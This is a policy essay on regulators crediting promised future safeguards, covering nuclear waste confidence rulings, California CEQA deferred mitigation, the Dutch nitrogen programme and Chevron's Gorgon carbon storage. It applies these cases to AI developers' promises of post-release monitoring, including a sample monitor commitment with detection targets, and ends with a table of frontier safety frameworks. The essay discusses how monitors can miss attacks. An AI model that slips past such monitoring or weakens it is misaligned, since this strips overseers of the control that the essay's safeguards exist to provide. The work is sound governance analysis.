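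The ACRS would still examine a design as unusual as Fermi 1, since the law requires it to review applications to build and operate power reactors. It would not examine a problem like Shoreham's because, according to Gayed, the rule excludes emergency planning outside the plant from the committee's reviews. The committee could also no longer start general studies on its own initiative. That loss has to be weighed against the time saved, because experts who can choose their own questions are most useful when the regulator has overlooked something.

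### The waste repository that never opened

Spent fuel from power reactors remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and the US government has long planned to bury it in a deep underground repository. In 1977 the NRC refused a request to stop licensing reactors until it could show that permanent disposal would be safe. It said it would not continue to license them without reasonable confidence that disposal would be available in due course. The NRC was relying on others to provide this safeguard, because it licenses repositories but does not build them.

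In *Minnesota v. NRC*, decided on May 23, 1979, the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the NRC's decision to let two plants, in Minnesota and Vermont, store more spent fuel on site. The plants' licences would expire between 2007 and 2009. The court sent the matter back to the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that an off-site solution would be available by then. If not, the NRC had to consider whether the fuel could stay safely at the plants after the licences expired. The court left the permissions in force while the NRC did this.

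The NRC replied in 1984 with a set of general findings known as the waste confidence decision. It revised them as the repository receded.

| Year | When the NRC expected a repository | How long it judged storage safe after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | Within the first quarter of the 21st century | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
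| 2014 | No date in the rule | A study of 60 years, a further 100 years, and indefinite storage |

The 1984 forecast was backed by the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which President Reagan signed in January 1983. Electricity companies paid into a dedicated fund, and the Department of Energy undertook to start taking their spent fuel by January 31, 1998. The plan had the named safeguard, budget, deadline and responsible organisation that a reviewer might ask for, but it still failed. In 2002 Congress approved a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada over the state's objection, and the department applied for a licence in 2008. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application, and Congress then stopped funding the project.

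No reactor had to close when the department missed its 1998 deadline. Power companies sued for breach of contract, and taxpayers have since paid them more than $10 billion. The payments cover much of the cost of continued storage but do not help get a repository built. The NRC's changing dates had even less effect, because the agency could replace any forecast that looked unrealistic and continue licensing.

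New York and other challengers went to court over the 2010 version, and the same appeals court struck it down in *New York v. NRC* on June 8, 2012. The judges held that the NRC had to assess the environmental consequences if the government never built a repository. They also found its analysis of 60 years of storage inadequate, because the NRC had judged future leaks from storage pools by looking at past ones and had not properly considered what would happen if the fuel in a pool caught fire. The court did not find that storage was unsafe.

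In August 2012, in response to the ruling, the NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the waste findings, a check that had been missing until then. Its staff continued their reviews, and existing reactors continued to run. The NRC lifted the suspension in August 2014, when it adopted a new rule on continued storage of spent fuel. The supporting study covered the possibility that a repository never opens, but the NRC still thought that one would most likely be available within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life. The appeals court upheld the new rule in June 2016.

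The NRC was more honest in 2014 than in its earlier findings, because it worked out the consequences without assuming that the promised repository would be built. Yet its analysis of indefinite storage depends on another promise, that institutions will continue to guard the fuel and replace the storage casks about once a century. The casks have a good safety record so far, and the NRC was right to distinguish them from the repository. But a few decades of safe storage cannot show that people will still be maintaining the casks in 500 years.

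### California's moratorium

Under a 1976 California law, no new nuclear plant can get state approval until the California Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated technology exists for the permanent disposal of high-level waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. A forecast that the technology will be developed is not enough, but the law does not require a repository to be open.

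The electricity companies argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The US Supreme Court agreed, but on April 20, 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, it upheld California's moratorium because it accepted that the state was acting for economic reasons. Without a way to dispose of waste, a plant might become unexpectedly expensive or have to shut down, and states may decide whether such a plant is a sensible source of power.

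The Energy Commission has never made the required finding, so the restriction has held for half a century. Because it applies before construction, sunk costs put little pressure on it. A legislature will find it much easier to refuse a reactor that nobody has started than to close one that supplies millions of people. The law also exempted plants that were already well advanced, including Diablo Canyon, which has produced waste since the 1980s.

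The moratorium rules out a source of low-carbon electricity, however safely a company could store the waste. It also makes California's decision depend on a federal programme that neither the state nor the developer can complete. The harm was probably modest for much of the period, because American companies ordered hardly any reactors after the 1970s, but it will grow if the new designs prove affordable. Supporters can reply that California has avoided adding to a problem that other states are still managing.

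In 2026 the United States still had no permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, and more than 90,000 tonnes of it remained in storage, mostly at the plants that had produced it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ended a legal challenge to a private site in Texas, but that site would store the fuel only temporarily. In January 2026 the Department of Energy asked states whether they would host nuclear "campuses", which could include waste disposal. TerraPower could get a permit in Wyoming without a permanent destination for its spent fuel, although it could not have got state approval for the same reactor in California.

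## Environmental permits that count future mitigation: California and the Netherlands

California will not approve a new reactor until a way to dispose of its waste exists, but the state's general environmental law is less strict. It lets a city or county approve a project before deciding exactly how to limit the damage, as long as the approval specifies the result that the mitigation must achieve. In 2015 the Netherlands went further and allowed new pollution partly because it expected other pollution to fall. European and Dutch judges rejected that approach, and thousands of projects stalled.

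### The sewage plant at Gualala

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. If the project may cause significant harm, the agency must prepare an environmental impact report, which describes the harm and the measures that would reduce it, and the public can comment. If the agency finds no such risk, it can issue a short "negative declaration" instead. An agency can therefore save a lot of work by deciding that a promised measure will keep the harm below the level that counts as significant.

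Mendocino County approved Harold Miller's plan for a 40-unit motel and a 120-seat restaurant in the small coastal town of Gualala before settling what protective measures the project would need. Its private sewage plant would spray treated water over about two acres of forest and meadow. Neighbours worried about water running downhill, so the county required two further studies after approval, and Miller had to adopt whatever protective measures the second one recommended. The permit even required the first study to conclude that the plant would not harm nearby sewage systems or groundwater.

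In *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988), Justice Newsom held that the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) did not allow a county to leave environmental studies until after it had approved a project. A study done after approval has less influence because the agency has already made its decision, and the public has no right to comment on it. In this case the county had also given the applicant, Miller, its own duty to investigate. The court also objected to the plan for sludge, which required Miller to get a disposal plan approved even though no county-run site would accept the sludge and nobody had suggested an alternative.

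The court did accept the conditions on air and water quality, because the county had good reason to expect that the plant could meet those standards, but the county had no such reason to expect that the irrigation would work. Miller's engineer assumed that 0.16 inches of water would be sprayed a day, and calculated that this was 73 per cent of what the site could lose through evaporation and plants. The plant's designers expected about 0.33 inches a day, which by his method is about one and a half times what the site could lose.

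### California's present test

The current rule is in the California Code of Regulations' *Consideration and Discussion of Mitigation Measures Proposed to Minimize Significant Effects*, better known as section 15126.4 of the CEQA Guidelines. Paragraph (a)(1)(B), which the state last amended in December 2018, forbids an agency to put off formulating its mitigation measures. However, the agency may leave the specific details until after approval if including them in the environmental review would be impractical or infeasible. It must then do three things:

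- commit itself to the mitigation
- adopt specific performance standards that the mitigation will achieve
- identify the types of action that can feasibly achieve those standards and that it will consider

The measures must also be fully enforceable, for example through permit conditions or a binding agreement. An agency may rely on a permit that another regulator will issue later, but only if it has substantial evidence that complying with the permit would reduce the harm to the specified standard. Miller's air and water conditions could probably pass this test, but his sludge condition would fail.

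An agency that cannot meet the test may still be able to approve the project by classifying the harm as significant and explaining why the benefits outweigh it. According to a legal commentary that the Court of Appeal quoted in 1991, if nobody can yet say how to prevent the harm, the agency should promise to look for a way but treat the harm as significant in the meantime; if prevention is known to be feasible and only the details are missing, the agency may rely on its commitment as evidence that it will prevent the harm. The test therefore determines whether the agency may count a promised mitigation, not whether the project is worth the risk without it.

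### A refinery and a convention centre

In July 2008 the city council of Richmond, near San Francisco, voted five to four to let Chevron upgrade its refinery. The California Court of Appeal's *Communities for a Better Environment v. City of Richmond* (2010) recounts that the city had estimated the upgrade would add up to 898,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. The city put off deciding whether this was significant until May 2008, which left little time to plan. It therefore gave Chevron up to a year after approval to hire an independent expert and submit a plan for cancelling out the whole increase. The city listed a few options, including better heat exchangers and carbon capture, but did not estimate how much any of them would reduce emissions.

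Chevron argued that "net zero" was a strict numerical performance standard. The target was clear, but the court found that the city had offered no assurance that Chevron could reach it and no objective criteria for judging success. The council would judge success itself a year later, presumably without a public process. The court called the listed measures "nonexclusive, undefined, untested and of unknown efficacy".

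Sacramento wanted to expand its convention centre. On the busiest possible weekday afternoon, the larger centre and two proposed office towers would leave drivers 2,621 parking spaces short. The city set a target of at most 90 per cent occupancy for parking in the area, paid for a study of downtown transport, and listed seven types of action, from limiting weekday events to building garages, without choosing among them. Justice DeCristoforo (1991), in *Sacramento Old City Assn. v. City Council*, accepted this plan and upheld the approval, although one of the three judges dissented.

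| Element | Richmond refinery | Sacramento convention centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to leave details until later | City recognised the harm too late to plan | Design still at an early stage; transport study to come |
| Commitment | Binding permit condition | City would write the plan itself and had funded the study |
| Performance standard | No net increase, but no objective way to judge success | At most 90 per cent of spaces occupied |
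| Feasible actions | A few options with no estimated effect | Seven familiar options, some with numbers of spaces |
| Outcome | Failed | Passed |

The Richmond plan failed mainly because of its list of actions. The city had a commitment and a target, but nobody had shown how Chevron could get from 898,000 tonnes to zero. In Sacramento, three parking projects already under discussion would have supplied 2,172 spaces, or 83 per cent of the shortfall, without the city restricting any events. The 90 per cent ceiling also gave the city a definite result to achieve, which anyone could check by counting cars.

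Courts have continued to reject plans that lack such a standard. Nossaman's *Double-Take* describes a 2012 decision against the city of Santee, whose plan to protect a rare butterfly let a nature preserve's manager decide how and when to tend the vegetation. The California Court of Appeal (2018) rejected a county's air quality measures because the county had not firmly committed to specific standards.

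An agency can also design a measure in full and then carry it out too late. The California Court of Appeal (2020) treated this as a separate problem when it reviewed Kern County's permit rules for oil and gas wells. It found that the county had put off either designing or carrying out its measures to protect water supplies. Under California law, mitigation generally has to be in place by the time the activity starts to cause significant harm. Without this requirement, a promise could satisfy all three parts of the test and still leave people exposed for years, for example if a plant opened before its filters were installed.

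Chevron also argued that the science of greenhouse gases was changing too fast for the city to commit to particular measures. AI developers say much the same about their own field. The court thought novelty made it more important to set out the measures early and in public. If they were not ready, it said, the city should have delayed the approval. A lower court had already halted construction of the project, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in July 2009. Richmond approved a revised version in 2014.

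### The Dutch nitrogen programme

Manure from farm animals gives off ammonia, a nitrogen compound that settles on the surrounding land and fertilises it. Fast-growing plants then crowd out those adapted to poor soil. Scientists expect lasting damage when the nitrogen a habitat receives exceeds a level called its critical load. According to *Cooperatie Mobilisation for the Environment and Vereniging Leefmilieu* (Kokott, 2018), nitrogen-sensitive habitats received more than this at 118 of the 162 Dutch sites in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas.

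Under the EU's Habitats Directive, authorities may approve a project likely to affect a protected site significantly only once they are certain that it will not harm the site's integrity. This is hard to show for a new farm near a bog that is already overloaded with nitrogen. The Netherlands therefore adopted a national programme for 2015 to 2021, known by its Dutch initials PAS, that was intended to both restore nature and make room for economic growth.

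The Dutch government expected cleaner animal housing, low-emission fertilisers and changes in feed to cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020 but, as a safety margin, counted only 6.4. It then used part of the expected fall to create "room for deposition", an allowance of extra nitrogen for each site, which provinces could allocate to new and growing businesses. They could allocate up to 60 per cent of it in the first three years of the six-year programme. Projects that would add no more than one mole of nitrogen (about 14 grams) per hectare a year needed no permit, though some had to be reported.

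The programme also included restoration work on the sites, such as changing water levels and managing vegetation. Officials would monitor nitrogen levels and could add measures or reduce the allowances if progress was too slow.

This promise was more careful than most that AI developers have made. The government had named the measures, discounted their expected effect by more than half and arranged to check the results. But a farm could start polluting as soon as it had permission, while the reductions that justified it might come years later or not at all. The discount was also applied nationally, and a large fall in ammonia across the country would not help a particular bog if the new farm beside it added more than its other neighbours cut.

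### Benefits that must be certain

Environmental groups challenged the permits, and in May 2017 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to a presentation from EUFJE, an association of European environmental judges, the Dutch court had doubts because an expert report had established that nobody could be sure which measures the authorities would carry out, when, or what the results would be.

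Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU on the case, liked having a national programme, because separate assessments of each farm could easily miss their combined effect. But she thought the assessment had to remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to each protected habitat, and that an overall decline in nitrogen was not enough if a site remained too polluted to recover. She also noted that the Dutch authorities had apparently considered it politically unfeasible to stay within the critical loads, and had tried to balance the benefits for nature against the burden on society. The directive has a separate procedure for such trade-offs, which allows a harmful project to go ahead for reasons of overriding public interest if there is no alternative and the state compensates for the damage.

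The CJEU (2018) ruled on November 7 that authorities may not count the benefits of future measures if those benefits are uncertain at the time of the assessment. Benefits may be uncertain because the authorities have not completed the steps needed to produce them, or because scientists cannot yet identify or quantify them. The formal ruling, reproduced in Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case*, covers measures created for the programme, ordinary conservation work and reductions that were expected anyway.

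The Dutch court had asked whether monitoring and later adjustments could make a difference. The CJEU accepted that supervising farms, with the power to penalise or even close them, could satisfy a separate duty to stop protected sites from deteriorating, but not that it could replace certainty before a permit is granted. By the time monitoring reveals a shortfall, a farm has already added its nitrogen, and the authorities have to restrict a business that has borrowed and built in reliance on its permit.

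### The stalled projects

On May 29, 2019, the Council of State ruled that authorities could not use the programme as a basis for granting permission. Permits that were no longer open to appeal remained valid, but pending applications lost their legal basis. By a widely quoted estimate, about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects stopped or fell behind. Several thousand businesses, many of them farms, had followed the government's rule that let small polluters go ahead without a permit. The ruling left them without legal authorization, and they suffered much of the harm from the government's mistake.

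The Dutch government cut the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour in March 2020, partly to make room for housebuilding. In 2021 it exempted the construction phase of projects from nitrogen assessments, but the Council of State rejected the exemption in November 2022. The test case was Porthos, a project meant to help the climate by storing carbon dioxide under the North Sea. The legal challenge delayed the project until August 2023, when its permits were upheld.

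Dutch judges have since tightened the rules further. Until two Council of State rulings on December 18, 2024, companies could offset new emissions against those that an existing permit already allowed, without applying for a new permit. De Brauw (2025), a law firm, explains that companies now need a permit to do this. Because giving up an unused allowance does not reduce pollution, they also cannot count emissions that they were allowed to produce but never did.

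The reductions themselves are still late. Dutch law requires 40 per cent of the nitrogen-sensitive protected area to be below its critical load by 2025, 50 per cent by 2030 and 74 per cent by 2035, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). In January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, the district court in The Hague ordered the state to meet the 2030 target. The state must pay €10 million if it fails, and an appeal does not suspend the order, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Netherlands ordered by court to reduce nitrogen emissions by 2030*. The law firm Houthoff reports that two Dutch government institutes expected the country to miss its targets under existing policy. One of them found that many sites would still receive too much nitrogen even if the Netherlands emitted none, partly because of pollution from abroad.

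The question has also come up in Ireland, which has allowed some farmers to spread more manure than the normal EU limit. In March 2026 an Advocate General gave an opinion in *An Taisce* (2026), a CJEU case partly about how Ireland should assess the effects on protected sites.

### A fixed result or a certain benefit

EU law also allows approval before every detail is settled. The CJEU decided *Holohan v An Bord Pleanála* (2018), which concerned an Irish road scheme, on the same day as the nitrogen case. The court allowed authorities to let the developer decide some matters later, such as the location of a construction compound. But the authorities had to be certain that the permit's conditions were strict enough to prevent harm to the protected site, whatever the developer chose.

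The two systems therefore differ mainly in how sure the authorities must be that the mitigation will work. A Californian agency needs substantial evidence, and DeCristoforo noted that a court may not overturn its decision just because the opposite conclusion would have been equally reasonable. A European authority must exclude reasonable scientific doubt. If Sacramento's extra traffic had threatened a protected habitat in Europe, its parking plan would probably have failed this test, because nobody knew which of the seven options the city would adopt or how well they would work together.

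California's approach fixes a target but lets engineers use a better method if one appears. Engineers often learn during construction which solution is best, and an agency that must choose too early may choose badly. The approach also avoids stopping useful projects over details that experienced builders know how to handle. But its success depends on somebody enforcing the target after the project is finished and has customers or tenants. The courts in these cases examined whether a plan was good enough to rely on, and a plan that passes can still fail in practice.

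The best argument for the European rule is the Dutch record. In 2015 the government promised reductions and let businesses use some of the expected benefit before the reductions had happened. Ten years later a court had to order it to meet its targets. Where a habitat is already overloaded and may not recover, relying on an optimistic forecast can cause permanent damage. Andy Palmen, the director of Greenpeace Netherlands, told Euronews (2025) that years of ignoring the problem had made nature worse and left the country in need of urgent measures.

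The European rule was nevertheless very expensive, and it blocked projects regardless of how much good they would do. A new housing estate may add only a trace of nitrogen, yet people who need homes have to wait when it is delayed. The demand for certainty was only partly to blame, though. The Netherlands had let its protected sites become so overloaded that almost any addition was a problem, and it then spent four years approving projects based on pollution cuts that had not yet happened. If it had reduced pollution first and granted allowances afterwards, it would have approved fewer projects at the start but would not have had to stop so many at once.

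Under California's more flexible rule, opponents can still delay a project for years by arguing that its mitigation plan is too vague. In 2025 the state exempted much new housing in existing urban areas from CEQA. The exemption is a crude way to reduce delay, since it also removes the duty to plan for the harm that some of those projects will cause.

### Rewriting a promise about monitoring

Under either test, an AI developer's promise of "state-of-the-art monitoring within six months of release" would not be grounds for reviewers to lower their estimate of the model's risk.

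Under the Californian test, the promise has a deadline but no performance standard. "State-of-the-art" only compares the monitor with other monitors, and the best one available might still miss most attacks. The developer has not said what kind of monitor it might build or given any reason to think it would work, and nobody can enforce the promise. Users would also have the model for six months before the safeguard arrived.

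A better version, with invented figures, might read:

> Until the monitor passes the test below, only 200 vetted testers will have access to the model, under supervision. An outside evaluator will stage 1,000 attacks on each route by which people or programs can reach the model. On every route, the monitor must flag at least 95 per cent of the attacks and no more than 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, and staff must receive each alert within 30 minutes. The monitor will use classifiers, probes, review by a second model, or a combination of these. The attached results show that two such combinations met this standard on our previous model. We aim for the monitor to pass within six months, and if it does not, access will remain limited to the testers. Our contract with the evaluator makes these terms binding, and the evaluator decides whether the monitor has passed.

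The developer also has to explain why it cannot settle the details now. It could reasonably say that engineers cannot finish tuning the probes until the model is complete. That reason would not justify leaving out the 95 per cent figure, which the developer can choose at any time.

With that explanation, the rewritten promise meets the Californian test. A developer would find the attached results hardest to supply. Without them, the promise would resemble Chevron's, with a clear target but no evidence that anyone could reach it. A developer who lacks those results should tell reviewers that the risk is significant and that it does not yet know how to reduce it.

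The developer now aims for general release in six months, whereas under the earlier plan the public would have used an unmonitored model during that time. As with a nuclear construction permit, reviewers can approve the plan early because most people are not exposed until the safeguard works. They still need to assess the risk from the 200 testers as if there were no monitor.

The rewritten promise would not earn credit under the European test when the developer made it. Good results on an earlier model make success likely, but the benefit on the new model is uncertain until the evaluator tests it. Reviewers could still approve the plan under strict conditions, as *Holohan* allows, because a late or failed monitor would only keep the model off the market.

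They would also have to be certain that a monitor that passed the test would prevent the harm. That is difficult with a 95 per cent detection rate, because one attack in 20 would get through even in the test, and real attackers might do better. The standard might be strict enough if a successful attacker could do only minor, reversible harm, but not if a single missed attack could help someone build a biological weapon. In that case the developer would need other safeguards or a much less capable model, or would have to argue, as under the directive's exception, that the public interest justifies the remaining risk.

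## The Gorgon gas project, which started before its carbon storage worked

Western Australia required Chevron, the operator of the Gorgon gas project, to store underground at least 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide it removed from the gas. This is the kind of numerical performance standard that California's rules require for future mitigation. But the state let Chevron start the plant before the storage worked. Chevron exported gas for more than three years before it stored any carbon dioxide, and in the year to June 2025 it stored only a quarter of what it removed.

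### Carbon storage and a nature reserve

About 14 per cent of the gas in the Gorgon reservoirs is carbon dioxide, compared with 2 to 2.5 per cent at the state's North West Shelf project. Chevron cools most of the gas into a liquid and sells it as liquefied natural gas (LNG). Carbon dioxide would freeze during cooling and block the equipment, so Chevron has to remove it first. The cheapest way to dispose of it is to vent it into the air.

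Chevron and its partners wanted to build the plant on Barrow Island, partly because they could inject the carbon dioxide into rock deep below it. The island is a nature reserve with Western Australia's highest level of protection. The state's Environmental Protection Authority (WA EPA), which advises the environment minister, opposed putting any industry there. WA EPA's *Gorgon Gas Development and Janz Feed Gas Pipeline* (2022) recounts that in 2006 the authority recommended rejecting the project, mainly because of the danger to wildlife. The authority also said the project would be unacceptable unless Chevron injected a high percentage of the carbon dioxide or made equivalent cuts by other means. The minister approved the project in September 2007 and a larger version on August 10, 2009.

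Condition 26 of the 2009 approval required Chevron to build a system that could inject all the carbon dioxide, and to use "all practicable means" to do so. Chevron also had to inject at least 80 per cent of what it would otherwise have vented, calculated as a five-year rolling average. The WA EPA had advised in 2009 that if storage failed for any reason, the government should reconsider letting Chevron process gas on the island. Condition 26 did not require storage to be working before exports could start, and did not define when the five years began.

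### From first exports to first injection

The first cargo of LNG left Barrow Island in March 2016, according to Offshore Energy's *Chevron marks 2,000th LNG cargo from Australian gas project* (2026). In December 2017 Chevron reported that it had not yet injected any carbon dioxide. In October 2018 it told the WA EPA that injection would start in the first quarter of 2019, but injection began on August 6, 2019. By then the system had cost A$2.5 billion, according to Paul's *Chevron faces possible fines for Gorgon LNG's emissions in Australia* (2019).

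WA EPA's *Gorgon Gas Development Revised and Expanded Proposal* (2019) attributes the delay to "technical issues". Press reports at the time described leaking valves and too much water in the pipeline to the injection wells. Carbon dioxide and water form an acid that corrodes steel, so Chevron had to fix this before it could run the system safely.

The averaging period eventually began on July 18, 2016, just over three years before the first injection. WA EPA expected the plant to remove 4.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at full production. At that rate, it would have vented about 13 million tonnes before injection began. It actually vented much less, because Chevron started its three production lines one after another and at first used gas from the Jansz field, which contains less carbon dioxide.

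A deal in November 2021 allows a closer estimate of how much carbon dioxide Chevron vented before the storage system started. Chevron agreed to provide offsets for 5.23 million tonnes, its shortfall over the first five years against the target of storing 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide it removed from the gas. It had injected about 5 million tonnes by then, so it must have removed about 12.8 million and vented 7.8 million. It vented 1 million of those tonnes in the year to June 2021 and some more in the first months after injection began, which leaves roughly 5 to 7 million tonnes vented before the system started. For comparison, the whole state emitted 81.7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020.

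### Why injection fell after 2020

When the system started, Chevron expected it to cut Gorgon's emissions by about 40 per cent and store more than 100 million tonnes over its life, according to SPE's *Chevron Starts Up Gorgon Carbon Dioxide Injection System*. In 2020, the first full year, Chevron reached full injection rates by the end of February and injected 3.3 million tonnes, close to the 3.4 million that WA EPA calculated it would need to meet the target.

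The rock under Barrow Island, the Dupuy Formation, already contained water. Injecting carbon dioxide raises the pressure, so Chevron needs wells to pump water out of the formation and equipment to dispose of it elsewhere. This pressure management system was not ready in 2020. Chevron's *Gorgon Project Carbon Dioxide Injection Annual Operational Report* for that year lists installing equipment to remove solids from the water as a task for 2021. According to PE Media Network's *Gorgon injected a third of carbon dioxide last year*, regulators limited injection rates until late 2021, and the wells then produced less water than Chevron needed.

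Chevron's best year therefore came before an essential supporting system worked, and reviewers would have been wrong to give the storage full credit based on the 2020 figures. The table shows annual figures in millions of tonnes from Chevron's *Gorgon Gas Development and Jansz Feed Gas Pipeline Five-year Environmental Performance Report* (2025).

| Year to June | Carbon dioxide removed from the gas | 80 per cent of that amount | Injected | Share injected |
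|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 2.17 | 68% |
| 2022 | 5.30 | 4.24 | 1.69 | 32% |
| 2023 | 5.10 | 4.08 | 1.72 | 34% |
| 2024 | 5.37 | 4.30 | 1.59 | 30% |
| 2025 | 5.23 | 4.18 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Total | 24.17 | 19.34 | 8.51 | 35% |

Elsewhere in the same document, Chevron puts the five-year total at more than 10.4 million tonnes, which its annual figures do not support.

The system might have missed the target even if it had worked as designed. Argus Media gives its capacity as 4 million tonnes a year, 76 per cent of what the plant removed in the year to June 2025. Chevron still expects to store more than 100 million tonnes, according to Chevron Australia's *Gorgon CCS fact sheet* (2025). It had injected about 11 million by May 2025, and injecting the remaining 89 million would take almost 70 years at the latest annual rate.

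Chevron is modifying six water wells and drilling two more, and plans a second project with five new water wells and two for carbon dioxide. In August 2026, large plumes of methane from Gorgon set off a United Nations warning. An investigation later found that Chevron had released the gas on purpose, according to Cedar News' *Probe finds Chevron methane plumes 'deliberately released'* (2026). *Giant Australian oil and gas project released massive methane cloud* (Bunch, 2026) reported that Chevron did this to ease pressure on the faulty carbon capture system. Methane traps far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, and the injection figures do not include it.

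### When the five years began

In April 2018 the minister asked the WA EPA to advise when the averaging period should start. Chevron argued that gas processing operations began only on July 30, 2018, when the state licensed all three production lines, and that until then it was still bringing the plant into steady operation.

WA EPA disagreed. Chevron had permission for a fourth line that it had not built, so by the same reasoning operations might never begin. WA EPA recommended a start date of July 14, 2016, when the state had licensed the first line. On May 29, 2020, the minister amended the condition to set the start date as July 18, 2016.

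The two years made a large difference. Suppose the plant removed the same amount of carbon dioxide every year. If the five-year period started in July 2016, Chevron would have injected nothing for the first three years, so even perfect injection afterwards would have given an average of only about 39 per cent. If it started in July 2018, Chevron's date, only the first year would have had no injection, and perfect injection from August 2019 would have brought the average to almost exactly 80 per cent. That would also have postponed the first verdict from July 2021 to July 2023.

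With the earlier date, the first five-year target was already out of reach when injection began, but the state could not declare it missed for another two years. Averaging over a long period suits equipment that breaks down occasionally, because a good month can make up for a bad one, but it works badly for a control that might never start, which needs its own deadline for starting.

### What an offset replaces

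Under the November 2021 deal, Chevron also agreed to invest A$40 million in lower-carbon projects in the state. The state's environment department had sent Chevron a notice of non-compliance without a fine, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Chevron hit with penalty-free non-compliance notice by WA govt*.

An offset is a certificate for a tonne of greenhouse gas that somebody else has kept out of the air or removed from it, for example by letting a forest regrow. In 2022 WA EPA recommended making offsets a permanent part of condition 26. Chevron would have to offset every tonne it did not inject, including the fifth that it could previously vent without offsetting. But WA EPA also proposed that Chevron no longer be required to inject 80 per cent, only to take every necessary measure that was reasonably available. If Chevron had taken those measures and still injected only 25 per cent, it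 could comply by buying offsets for the rest.

The minister issued new conditions in October 2022, which Chevron confirms require it to offset any carbon dioxide it does not inject. From then until June 2025, that amounted to roughly 10 million tonnes.

For the climate, a good offset can replace the missing storage. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, so preventing a tonne elsewhere cancels out one vented at Gorgon. WA EPA had already accepted equivalent cuts as an alternative to storage in 2006. But an offset has to represent a real reduction that would not have happened anyway. When WA EPA recommended the rule, the federal government was reviewing concerns about how some Australian credits had been verified. WA EPA expected enough assurance by 2025, when Chevron would first need the credits, so the alternative to storage also relied on assurance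 that was not yet available.

The state accepted industry on Barrow Island, a nature reserve, partly because the carbon dioxide could be stored underground there. An offset, such as a forest in another state, may balance the emissions, but it does not justify the choice of site. In 2022, the WA EPA nevertheless did not recommend that the government reconsider that choice.

Offsets can also weaken the incentive to repair the system. IEEFA, a research group critical of the project, estimated that storage cost A$265 a tonne in the year to June 2025, several times the usual price of an Australian carbon credit. That figure rises as injection falls, so it overstates the cost of storing one more tonne with the existing equipment. Even so, a company may find credits cheaper than new wells. Chevron has chosen to drill anyway, partly to reduce its reliance on credits, according to Energy News Bulletin's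 *Chevron pushes Gorgon CCS upgrade*.

### Whether the plant should have waited

Chevron told WA EPA that it had disclosed the uncertainties from the beginning and had always expected to take several years to reach its long-run injection rate. Engineers can study a rock formation in advance, but they learn how it responds to millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide mainly by injecting it, and the gas plant supplies the carbon dioxide. Chevron has found no sign of leakage to the surface. A spokesperson quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Carbon capture was spruiked as a way of limiting our emissions* blamed the need to manage pressure, not the technology. Energy News Bulletin reported that Chevron has "taken exception" to being called a failure.

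The need for tuning explains a slow start better than it explains this record. If Chevron had been learning to run the system well, the share of carbon dioxide injected should have risen, but it fell from 68 to 25 per cent in four years. Geology doesn't explain the three-year delay before August 2019 either, because engineers can find water in a pipeline and leaking valves without injecting anything into the rock. Chevron could have fixed these problems before it exported gas at scale, so critics who think operation should have waited have a strong case about those three years.

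Their case is weaker for the later period. The storage system would have passed any reasonable starting test in 2020, when it ran at close to the required rate for most of the year. Requiring it to pass such a test would not have prevented the decline that followed, so the state also needed a rule for what happens when a working control deteriorates.

The WA EPA identified one in 2022, when it noted that Chevron could deal with the pressure problem by producing less gas. This would have been expensive. Chevron injected 1.33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the year to June 2025, and for that to be 80 per cent of what it removed, it would have had to remove about two thirds less. It might have made up some of the lost production by using more gas from the Jansz field, as it did during commissioning. But customers would probably still have received less gas, and some might have burned coal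 instead. Because offsets can at least partly cancel the climate damage, a government could reasonably decide that such a cut was not worth it.

### Risks that cannot be offset

If a missing monitor lets someone build a biological weapon, the AI developer cannot offset the deaths by preventing the same number elsewhere. Offsets are the main argument for operating while a mitigation falls short, so without them the developer can limit the harm only by reducing the activity.

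A rule for AI could therefore tie the scale of use to the safeguard's proven capacity. If a developer's staff can investigate the alarms from 10,000 users, the developer should not admit a million while it hires more people. If a fault halves the number of alarms the staff can handle, the developer should halve the number of users until it repairs the fault. The capacity test should also cover supporting systems, since Gorgon's injection wells depended on pumps and filters that were not ready.

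The developer would also have to meet the standard continuously. A monitor that ran four days out of five would satisfy an 80 per cent average, but attackers could wait for the day it was off.

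## What other AI developers' frameworks and AI laws say about planned safeguards

Western Australia made Chevron's storage target a legal condition. AI developers usually set their own targets, in frameworks they can change. Since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and since August the European Commission has been able to order a dangerous model off the market. But neither California nor the EU requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

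### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Four large developers besides OpenAI and Anthropic updated their frameworks in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June.

| Developer | Safeguards for the highest threshold | What must wait for them | Who decides | Later reporting |
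|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A recommended security level; other safeguards may be chosen when a model gets there | Public release and risky internal use; further training needs only adequate security | An unnamed "governance function" | Yearly internal review of the framework |
| Meta | A required result, with some example scores | Development and release | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | A public report with each major release |
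| xAI | None listed by level | Development, release and use, if xAI finds the risk unacceptable | Nobody named | xAI documents its results but does not promise to publish them |
| Microsoft | Likely security measures, with "further work" needed | Development and release, if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough | Executive Officers or their delegates | Public information on each model's evaluations and risk rating |

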